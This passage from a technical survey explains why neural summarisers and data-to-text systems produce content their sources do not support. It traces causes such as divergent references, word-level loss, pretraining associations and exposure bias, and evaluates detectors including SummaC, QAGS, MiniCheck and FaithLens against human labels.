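where $\vDash$ means "entails". The document alone does not establish the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. In their example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary has Nicklaus winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, since the green jacket is the winner's prize. Someone who knew nothing about golf would find no support for it. The boundary between inference and addition thus depends partly on what the reader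 already knows, and the earlier studies had left each annotator to draw it.

On average, 9% of the sentences in this study were out-dependent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the annotators judged 6% of sentences unfaithful and placed another 16% in a "not sure" group, which consists mostly of out-dependent sentences. Its error rate is 6%, or 22% if the "not sure" sentences are counted as errors.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that researchers settle such questions in advance by stating which facts a text has to match and which source prevails in a conflict. In its example of a news summary, the article is the only authority. This would make clear which rule a given error rate depends on, though it would not end the disagreement over which rule is better.

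This choice can reverse the ranking of people and machines. Under the source-only rule, 26.9% of the 2020 pretrained transformer's summaries were free of unsupported content, compared with 23.1% of those by BBC journalists. Later studies that checked language models only against the source also rated them above human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead used four automatic methods to check claims in human and model summaries against outside sources, and the human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. It attributes the difference to human writers adding context on purpose more often and models fabricating more of what they add.

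## Why training produces fluent text that the source does not support

A BBC journalist can add a detail to an introduction that is missing from the rest of the article, such as a politician's first name or the year of an election. A network trained on that introduction has to predict the detail even though its input doesn't contain it. Researchers call this mismatch between the source and the reference "divergence". It is the most direct explanation for invented content, and it is easy to trace in the basketball reports.

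### References that contain more than the source

RotoWire's writers usually finish with each team's next game, which the tables do not cover. Suppose a reference ends with "Northport will host Millbrook on Friday". In a league of 30 teams, Northport has 29 possible opponents, and without a schedule the network can only learn how common each one is. If all are equally common, the name "Millbrook" adds $\ln 29$, or about 3.4, to the loss. That is a large increase, but predicting that the text ends before this sentence would increase the loss more, because the network would then give a very low probability to every reference that continued. Training therefore teaches the network to write a sentence about the next game and fill in an opponent, which accounts for many of the wrong teams and weekdays that Thomson and Reiter counted.

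The schedule is only part of the problem. Wang went through 30 RotoWire reports and sorted the 157 statements about statistics that had no matching record in the tables:

| Kind of statement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| History | A player's career high or recent average | 43.9% |
| Schedule | The next game | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | A winning shot with one second left | 14.7% |
| Inference | A player carried the team to victory | 14.7% |
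| Combined statistics | Two players' joint total | 5.7% |

Wang then removed most of the unsupported content from the training reports and retrained three networks, keeping their other settings the same. RG precision rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points. For the 2017 system, it rose from 74.8% to 79.9% on the test games. RG excludes sentences about the schedule, so the gain came from statistics that the tables did contain. Wang argues that the unsupported numbers had made it harder for the networks to learn when and where to copy.

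The cleaning experiment is better evidence than a count of unsupported sentences, because it changed only the training text. But the cleaning also turned number words into digits and gave each player and team a single name, which may have produced some of the improvement. A fifth of the facts extracted from the 2017 system's output were still wrong afterwards, so divergence between the source and the training text cannot be the whole cause.

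WikiBio, a collection of one-sentence biographies, has the same fault. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra et al., 2019) reports that 62% of WikiBio's references contain information missing from the table. For example, the table for the drummer Michael Dahlquist gives his dates, occupation and instrument, but the reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. No network could get "Silkworm" from that table, but it could learn that a sentence about a drummer normally names a band. One of the paper's hypothetical outputs puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead.

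However, a network need not reproduce every pattern in its reference texts. In the same study, crowdworkers compared pairs of biographies, with instructions to penalise any information that was not in the table, even if it was true. They rated the best network's sentences above the human-written references.

Divergence between source articles and reference summaries also explains additions better than distortions. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the references were introductions that BBC journalists had written to their own articles. These introductions misrepresented the articles less than half as often as the summaries produced by networks trained on them, so the networks can't have learned most of their distortions from the references.

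### A loss that counts every word alike

Even with perfect references, the training loss gives accuracy no special weight. Suppose the reference reads "Northport beat Eastvale" and the network divides its probability equally between "beat" and "defeated". The word adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. A number adds the same amount if the network divides its probability equally between Dana Reed's 12 rebounds and an incorrect 21, even though choosing 21 would make the report false and choosing "defeated" would not.

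Over a whole report, the statistics are a small part of the total. Take a report of 300 words, of which 25 are statistics. One network gives the correct statistic a probability of 0.9 each time, another gives it 0.5, and they predict the other 275 words equally well. If both pick words at random according to their probabilities, the better network writes 2.5 wrong statistics per report on average and the worse one writes 12.5. The difference in loss per word is

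$$\frac{25 \times \ln(0.9/0.5)}{300} \approx 0.049$$

and $e^{0.049}$ is about 1.05, so the worse network's perplexity is only 5% higher.

A network that writes five times as many wrong statistics as another could still have the same loss if it predicted the rest of the text better. It would need to raise the probability of each of the other 275 words by 5.5%, for example from 0.40 to 0.42.

The error counts in this example assume sampling words at random from the predicted probabilities. Greedy search would make no mistakes if the correct number always had a probability just above 0.5. In real networks that probability varies more, so an average of 0.5 can include statistics that the network predicts almost perfectly and others for which the most probable value is wrong.

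The arithmetic shows only that networks can differ greatly in accuracy while differing little in loss. In the 2017 experiments, two networks with almost equal perplexity did differ by 24 points in RG precision. Of two networks that write ordinary words equally well, the one with more accurate statistics still has the lower loss, but the difference is very small. This fits the observation by Maynez and colleagues that training on word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

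### Expectations that override the source

A decoder combines what the source contains with what usually comes next in texts of the same kind. When the source gives it little guidance, the usual continuation can win. Researchers have looked for this by measuring how uncertain a model is before each word, using the entropy of its predictions:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

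The sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to one word, and $\ln 10$, about 2.3, when it divides the probability equally among ten words.

Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured the entropy of next-word predictions in two pretrained summarisers, BART and PEGASUS. They compared pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the article with pairs that are new. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 for pairs found in the article and 2.27 for new ones. On XSum, the medians were closer, at 1.20 and 1.75.

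The pattern within sentences also differed. On CNN/DailyMail, the models' uncertainty was high for roughly the first fifth of a sentence and then fell sharply, which is consistent with selecting a source sentence and copying it. On XSum, uncertainty stayed fairly high until about four-fifths of the way through. A model writing in the XSum style therefore has relatively little guidance from the article for most of its one-sentence summary. However, Xu and colleagues did not check whether the summaries were accurate, and a word pair that is not in the article may still be a good paraphrase.

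van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, connected entropy to unsupported content. They took the 500 XSum introductions that annotators had already marked for hallucinations and measured a summariser's entropy before each word. BART's averaged 3.12 before the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 before supported words. In natural logarithms, that is the difference between choosing among about 23 equally likely words and about 11. A transformer without pretraining showed a similar gap, 4.20 against 3.69. The proposed explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on words that were frequent in its training data, whatever the source contains.

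The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. A word that does not follow from the article is bound to be harder to predict from it. Because journalists wrote these passages, the measurement does not show what BART itself writes when its entropy is high.

van der Poel and colleagues also tried a more direct test. Whenever entropy passed a threshold, they penalised words that a language model considered likely without seeing the article. If general expectations were causing the errors, the summaries should have become more faithful. One automatic score rose slightly, from 0.155 to 0.167 for the model without pretraining and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, while another fell for both. The researchers trusted the score that rose, because its detector was designed for XSum, but these are small changes in an imperfect measure.

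Another way to find which words a model would predict regardless of the source is to remove the source. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) found that some of a full summariser's predictions barely differed from those of models that received no article. On XSum, many of these were two-word phrases that are very common in its training summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, a pretrained model that had never been trained to summarise sometimes gave the next word a suspiciously high probability, probably because it had memorised the article and its summary during pretraining. Such words can be accurate even though the model did not draw them from the article it was given. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) suggests, more narrowly, that an article's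 topic triggers text typical of that topic at the expense of the article's details.

#### Names and nationalities

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which states its subject's nationality, and changed only the subject's name, replacing it with one from another country. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, still "a former athlete from France". In BART's summary, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

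The researchers also tested the pretrained models before they had learned to summarise, asking them to complete sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of ...". The table compares how often each model could place a name with how often its summaries gave the inserted name's nationality instead of the one in the biography:

| Origin of the inserted name | BART: placed the name correctly | BART: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: placed the name correctly | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary |
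|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Across countries, the correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for each model. Only the name changed, so the name must have caused the errors, and the correlation suggests that associations from pretraining were the reason. Memorised biographies are a less likely explanation, because BART still made the mistake for 26% of Chinese and 32% of Vietnamese names taken from outside Wikipedia, compared with 4% of German and 2% of French ones.

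A strong association between a name and a nationality is not enough to cause an error, though. BART matched about a third of the African names to the correct nationality but rarely inserted those nationalities into its summaries. Errors also depended on the rest of the biography. A European name led to an error in 21% of Asian and African biographies but only 6% of American and European ones.

Copying from the source prevented some of these errors. PEGASUS, which copied about eight consecutive words at a time, made far fewer than BART, which copied only about two. Fine-tuning BART on more extractive datasets, CNN/DailyMail and the *New York Times*, also reduced the errors, but the countries with the strongest associations still had the most. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data affects how often a model's learned associations override the source more than it affects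 which associations do so.

### Exposure bias

During training, the decoder predicts each word of a reference summary from the human-written words before it. When it generates a new summary, the preceding words are its own. The effect of this mismatch is called exposure bias. The decoder never encounters its own mistakes in training, so it is not trained to recover from them. It may also learn to rely too heavily on the preceding text, which was always correct in training, and too little on the source.

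Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They trained German-to-English networks on medical texts and evaluated them on IT, law, subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. One network translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets.

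To reduce exposure bias, the researchers continued the training with a different objective, called minimum risk training. For each German sentence $x$, the network generated four translations of its own, and training minimised their expected error:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is one of the network's translations, $P$ is its probability relative to the other three, and $\Delta$ is one minus its BLEU score against the human translation $y$. The network now learned from its own translations. On the unfamiliar subjects, hallucinations fell from 33% of translations to 26%, and from 35% to 29% in a second version of the network.

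The researchers also examined how the network could continue a translation that had started wrongly. They compared the probability that the ordinary network gave to each correct translation with the probability it gave to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so the network's later predictions did little to stop it from continuing a wrong start. On medical texts, the correct opening was much more probable than the random one, which made a wrong start unlikely.

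This also helps to explain why hallucinations became more frequent with a wider beam search, which keeps more bad openings long enough for probable continuations to make up for them. When the search kept 50 unfinished translations instead of 1, the hallucination rate rose from 27% to 39%. After minimum risk training, the rate rose less, from 24% to 32%.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to summarisation. Even in translation, about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. This training also scored whole sentences rather than single words, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to exposure bias. The problem was serious only on unfamiliar subjects. On the familiar medical texts, 1% to 2% of translations were hallucinations, and the researchers did not report whether minimum risk training reduced that rate. Summarisation studies usually test a model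 on articles from the same outlet as its training data, which is closer to the medical test, yet they find far more unsupported content. Part of that difference comes from how errors are defined, since a single invented first name counts in XSum, while a translation counted as a hallucination only if the whole output was unrelated to the source.

The basketball reports also offer little evidence that mistakes compound, since errors other than guesses about the next game did not increase towards the end. Van der Poel and colleagues describe the link between exposure bias and hallucination as tentative, and note that the evidence comes from translation. Exposure bias is a plausible contributor to hallucination in summarisation, but nobody has measured the size of its effect well.

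### Statements that need calculation

Sometimes the source contains everything needed for a true statement, but the information is spread across several records, so copying one record is not enough. Examples are half-time scores, double-doubles, and the claim that a player led the team, which requires checking every teammate's numbers.

A network can in principle learn rules such as the definition of "double-double", but the reference summaries contain only the resulting word or number, not how it was derived. RotoWire has about 3,400 training reports, and a shortcut may predict the right word often enough to reduce the loss. For example, a network could learn to write "double-double" after any impressive set of figures without learning the definition.

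Thomson and Reiter found 474 number errors in 60 reports. Both copying and calculation mistakes were common, but they do not give separate totals. Among word errors, the most frequent was "led", with 40 mistakes, followed by "double-double", with 23. "Double-double" is the stronger example because it has an exact definition, whereas "led" can refer to rebounds or assists as well as points, and the annotators occasionally disagreed about it.

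Facts that can be calculated from the source can also be mistaken for divergence. Wang counted two players' joint total as unsupported because no single record contained it, although anyone could get it by addition. Better arithmetic would help a system produce the joint total, but a career high can't be derived from the table, so the system would need more data to report it.

### Which causes remain in large language models

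A current language model usually receives the source and an instruction to summarise it in its prompt. It may never have trained on a dataset like RotoWire or XSum, which would make it less likely to imitate the additions in their reference summaries. But its developers have still trained it to produce likely text. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination in these models into data, training and inference (when the model generates text). It also allows for combined causes, such as biased training data made worse by unstable decoding.

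Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that some errors would follow from pretraining even if the training data contained none. They compare writing with a simpler task, which is to sort valid responses from erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if one treats responses above a certain probability as valid. A model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

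$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's responses that are wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the model's error rate when classifying responses from an equal mixture of valid and erroneous ones. For each prompt $c$, $\mathcal{V}_c$ is the set of valid responses and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the set of erroneous ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training data. It is normally small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

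For example, a question about a stranger's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the fraction in the formula is tiny. If the birthday never appeared in the training data, the model cannot tell which date is right. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

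The result covers prompts, and the researchers state that it applies to models that retrieve documents, which is close to summarisation. But it is more relevant to some summary errors than others. If the prompt gives Dana Reed 12 rebounds, the model has the right number, and the theorem does not imply that it will get it wrong. If the source omits the next opponent or the first name of a "Mr Goldsmith", the missing detail is more like a birthday. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that a model will invent missing details, but it explains less about why a model would misread details it has. A source also has a great many valid summaries, which can make the fraction in the formula large and so weaken the guarantee.

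Later training could teach a model to leave out details that the source does not support. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores zero. They say this marking also fails to reward leaving out a dubious detail. However, the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and a summary can usually omit a doubtful detail without losing marks unless the grader is looking for it. The argument makes guessing in summaries plausible, but they did not test it on summaries.

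Models that write out intermediate steps now have less trouble with calculation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly found one. A summariser that writes down both quarter scores before adding them should benefit in the same way.

*AdvSumm* (2025) again found more name-related nationality errors for Asian countries, but it tested BART, an older model, so it does not show how often current models make these errors.

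Long summaries give some new support to the idea that errors build up. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that long summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, became less faithful towards the end. On CNN/DailyMail, the faithfulness of the human references dipped around the middle and then recovered, while the model's score fell below 0.6 in the final part. This makes it less likely that the model's decline occurs only because any summary ends with less important material. It doesn't show that exposure bias is the cause, since a model could also drift from a long source for other reasons.

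#### What attention reveals

If hallucination came from ignoring the source, a model's attention weights should show it, and in translation they often do. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) compared attention in 324 hallucinated and 2,882 correct translations. In the correct translations, attention moved quickly around the source for roughly the first quarter of the output. In the hallucinated ones, it stayed on a few positions from the first word.

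One detection method measures how concentrated attention is by calculating how much work it would take to spread it evenly over the source. It detected translations with no connection to the source with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a hallucinated translation as more suspicious than a correct one 94% of the time. The method was barely useful for news summaries. Using the model T5, it classified summaries as faithful or unfaithful with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where guessing would achieve 50%. A trained checker that compared the summary with the article reached 70% on CNN/DailyMail and 74% on XSum.

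Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that a model can attend to the right words and still misrepresent them in its summary. It might concentrate on "if a federal judge approves" and write that the judge had approved, and its attention would look normal. This reading is reasonable, but the weak result could partly reflect the method. The researchers describe evenly spread attention as the warning sign, yet they report that attention was more concentrated in hallucinated translations than in correct ones. They also chose the threshold for summaries on the same data they used for the test, which biases even the 57% upward. Both T5 and the translation model are also much older than current language models.

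Developers of newer systems have also been cautious about attention. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, measures how strongly each sentence of a draft attends to the source. It uses this score as a sign that the model relied on the source, and runs a separate check to decide whether the source supports the sentence.

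## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

An automatic check can compare a finished summary with its source, regardless of how the summariser works. For articles, where RG does not apply, researchers have used entailment models, question answering, verification of single claims, and language models acting as judges. These checks need no reference summary.

### Entailment

The source should entail every sentence of a faithful summary, and models that recognise entailment already existed. They learn from many sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), however, a model trained on such pairs scored about 52% on summary sentences, where guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on fact-checking data did no better.

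Kryściński and colleagues therefore built their own checker, FactCC, and trained it on errors that a program had made by rule. The program picks a sentence from a news article and alters it:

- To make a correct example, it translates the sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording but normally not the meaning.
- To make an incorrect example, it swaps a name, number or pronoun for another, or negates the verb, so that "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

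FactCC takes a whole article and one summary sentence, and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. It was trained on about a million examples, some with words repeated or deleted at random, because clumsy wording alone does not make a sentence false. It scored 74% on 503 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand.

FactCC is limited by the kinds of errors its rules can produce. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to create by rule. It also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it can miss a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple artificial errors do not resemble the errors systems make on XSum.

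A second version of FactCC highlights the suspicious words and the relevant part of the article. With these highlights, crowdworkers checked a sentence in 178 seconds on average instead of 225. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

#### The SummaC calculation

*SummaC* (Laban et al., 2021) gives a different explanation for the early failures. Researchers were giving whole articles to entailment models that had been trained on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. When the model compared that sentence with each source sentence separately, the highest probability was 0.04.

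SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences. An entailment model estimates the probability $E_{ij}$ that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. For each of the $N$ summary sentences, SummaC keeps the highest probability, and then it averages these:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

Suppose a short article reads: "Northport beat Eastvale 102–95 on Friday. Dana Reed joined Northport from Millbrook in May. She scored 31 points in the win." The summary reads: "Northport won against Eastvale. Reed, a former Millbrook player, scored 31 points." An entailment model might give these probabilities:

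| | Source sentence 1 | Source sentence 2 | Source sentence 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.95 + 0.30)/2, or 0.625, even though the summary is faithful. Its second sentence combines Reed's former club, from one source sentence, with the 31 points, from the next. Neither source sentence entails the whole claim, so both probabilities are low, and the calculation has no step that combines the two source sentences.

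In the example from Laban and colleagues, the three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. That summary contains an unsupported sentence but still scores higher than the faithful one about Reed. A cut-off of 0.65 would misclassify both summaries.

Comparing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences at once would solve the problem here, but not if the two facts were several paragraphs apart. In the researchers' tests, this change raised the accuracy of their best version, SummaC-Conv, only from 74.4% to 74.7%. SummaC-Conv replaces the maximum with a small trained network that uses the whole distribution of probabilities for each summary sentence. The plain maximum gave 72.1%, and FactCC scored 62.8% on the same benchmark, which combines six sets of human judgements.

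### Questions and answers

Question-answering metrics check individual details. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, start from a summary sentence and proceed as follows:

1. A program selects a name or noun phrase in the sentence as the expected answer.
2. A language model turns the rest of the sentence into a question.
3. A second model answers the question from the source.
4. The program counts the words that the two answers share and averages the result over all the questions.

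One article reported that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return from injury, but the summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid. FEQA generated a question about who could return alongside Reid. The answer it extracted from the article, "Ross Wallace", had no overlap with the summary's "Dean Marney".

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents QAGS, which also writes its questions from the summary but has a model answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Asked who had scored a first try of the season in a rugby report, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. Both names appear in the article, so a search for names missing from it would not have caught the error.

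On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best score based on shared words. With five questions per summary instead of the usual 20, the correlation fell to 0.42. On XSum it was only 0.17, even though the researchers had put the journalist's introduction back into each article so that its details could be found there. FEQA's correlations were 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. These figures don't show which metric is better, because Durmus and colleagues left copied sentences, which are the easiest to judge, out of their test of FEQA.

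An error at any step can make the score wrong. Durmus and colleagues examined 100 of FEQA's questions and found 94% mostly grammatical and correct, but the answering model handled only 78% correctly. Its usual errors were answering questions that the article didn't answer and missing answers that were there. Counting shared words also penalises correct answers. If the summary has "Donald Trump" and the model answers "the President of the United States Donald Trump", only two of the model's eight words match. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so the F1 score is only 0.4.

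In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared options for each of the four steps. The choice of question generator and the ability to recognise unanswerable questions made the most difference. Their metric discards any question that the summary cannot answer and uses a trained model to compare the answers. It outperformed earlier question-answering metrics by 14% on the SummaC benchmark and also beat the best entailment metric.

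Combining the question-based check with an entailment model improved the results again. The researchers' toy example suggests why the two might complement each other. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited", and the summary has the Knicks beating the Bucks. The entailment model gives the summary a support score of 0.03 from the first sentence and 0.08 from the second. The higher score is used, even though it comes from the irrelevant sentence about the fans. That score is rightly low but doesn't show where the error is, while asking "Who did the Knicks beat?" does. Question-based checks are slower, though. On the same hardware, the entailment-based SummaC processed more than 430 articles a minute and the question-based FEQA processed 34.

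### Splitting a summary into claims

FActScore (2023) uses a language model to split a text into atomic claims and checks each one against reference documents. The score is a form of precision: the share of claims that the documents support. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. A summary of a single article would need only one check per claim.

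One summary in *MiniCheck* stated that some airlines considered weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagreed. It contains four claims:

- Some airlines call weather uncontrollable.
- Some airlines call labour problems uncontrollable.
- Experts disagree about the weather.
- Experts disagree about labour problems.

In the source, the expert accepts the airlines' weather excuse and rejects only their labour excuse. The third claim is therefore unsupported, although the whole sentence sounds right.

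MiniCheck learns to handle such sentences without splitting them first. Its training data also address the weakness in the Reed example, where the evidence is spread over two source sentences. For each training example, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support a claim only when combined. It then writes one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them. The first document supports the claim and the second normally doesn't, so the model has to learn to combine evidence. Other examples use real documents with sentences removed. The best version had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

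Later evidence suggests that splitting adds little accuracy. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the claims in its benchmark into smaller ones before ten detectors checked them. No detector's average score changed by more than half a point. Splitting may still help a person who has to correct the summary, since it shows which part of a sentence is wrong.

It can also hide a context error such as "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", because the claim is true on its own.

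### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the whole check from a prompt containing the source, the summary and an instruction. It returns a verdict or a rating, with reasons if requested. This takes no special training, but the result can depend heavily on the instruction. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, tested four published prompts with ChatGPT. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by the newest systems in their study, ChatGPT scored 66.2% with a prompt for a plain yes-or-no verdict and 49.7%, no better than guessing, with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

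Those results are from an early ChatGPT. Newer models are much better judges, though they cost more to run, which is the reason for training smaller specialised detectors. FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict with an explanation. Si and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each training example. The researchers discarded examples with the wrong verdict. They also discarded explanations that did not make the right verdict more probable, and examples that did not help with a varied set of other cases.
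2. **Reinforcement learning.** FaithLens then produced its own answers and earned rewards for a correct verdict and the right format. It earned another reward if its explanation led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct verdict.

The filtering cut the training set from 52,000 examples to 28,000, and without it FaithLens's average score would have been 81.2 instead of 86.4. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, over 12 datasets. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 80.7. The gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

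The explanation reward can favour an explanation that leads another model to the right verdict even if it isn't the reason FaithLens reached that verdict. Users should therefore treat the explanation as a pointer to the evidence.

### Tests against human labels

To test a detector, researchers run it on summaries that people have already labelled and count how often the two agree. Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common. In SummEval, one of the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark, 91% of the test summaries are consistent with their articles, so a program that approved everything would be right 91% of the time. Most studies therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

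$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful summaries accepted}}{\text{all faithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful summaries rejected}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}}\right)$$

The program that approves everything scores 50% on this measure.

Many detectors return a number, so someone also has to choose the cut-off between faithful and unfaithful summaries. Tang and colleagues found that with a separate cut-off for each dataset, SummaC-Conv was the best of nine detectors on CNN/DailyMail summaries by recent systems, at 70.3%. With one cut-off for all the datasets, it fell to 61.0%, the lowest of the five specialised detectors. A user with no labelled summaries from their own system can't tune the cut-off, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they would get.

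#### Older and newer summarisers

AggreFact, the benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled, combines nine sets of human labels and groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The older group includes the pointer-generator and bottom-up systems. The newer group consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the detectors, with a separate cut-off for each dataset where a detector needed one:

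| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, older | CNN/DailyMail, newer | XSum, older | XSum, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC, plain maximum | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors in the study did worse on the newer summaries, and the five specialised ones lost about ten points on average. The newer systems made subtler errors than the older ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. Most of the labelled summaries came from older systems, so the decline didn't show in the overall average. XSum shows no such pattern, perhaps because the detectors already did poorly on the older summaries there.

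Summaries by large language models can be even harder to check. In FaithBench, the best of 12 detectors was GPT-4-Turbo, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. MiniCheck's best version scored 55%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45%, which is worse than guessing. These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five detectors disagreed, so those five could hardly have scored well. But GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck were not among the five and also scored poorly, so the summaries were hard for other detectors too.

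People also found the cases hard. Bao and colleagues used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. When they worked separately in the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It improved greatly after they discussed their differences.

Stronger judges have since done much better on FaithBench. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested FaithJudge, which gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%. Some of the improvement must come from the marked examples, which the earlier detectors did not have and which would not normally be available for a new article.

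On CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART-generation systems, where older detectors had struggled, FaithLens scored 84.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. On two sets of language-model summaries of interviews and meetings, FaithLens scored 85.1 and 87.2. These are macro-F1 scores on cleaned labels, so the exact improvement over the AggreFact results is unclear, but current detectors seem to have regained much of the accuracy that older ones lost on BART-generation summaries. The benchmark that supplied all these summaries dates from 2024, so detectors may be less accurate on summaries by 2026 models.

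Errors in the human labels limit all of these tests. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. Si and colleagues used a cleaned benchmark because an earlier study had judged 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled. With that many doubtful labels, a difference of one or two points between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

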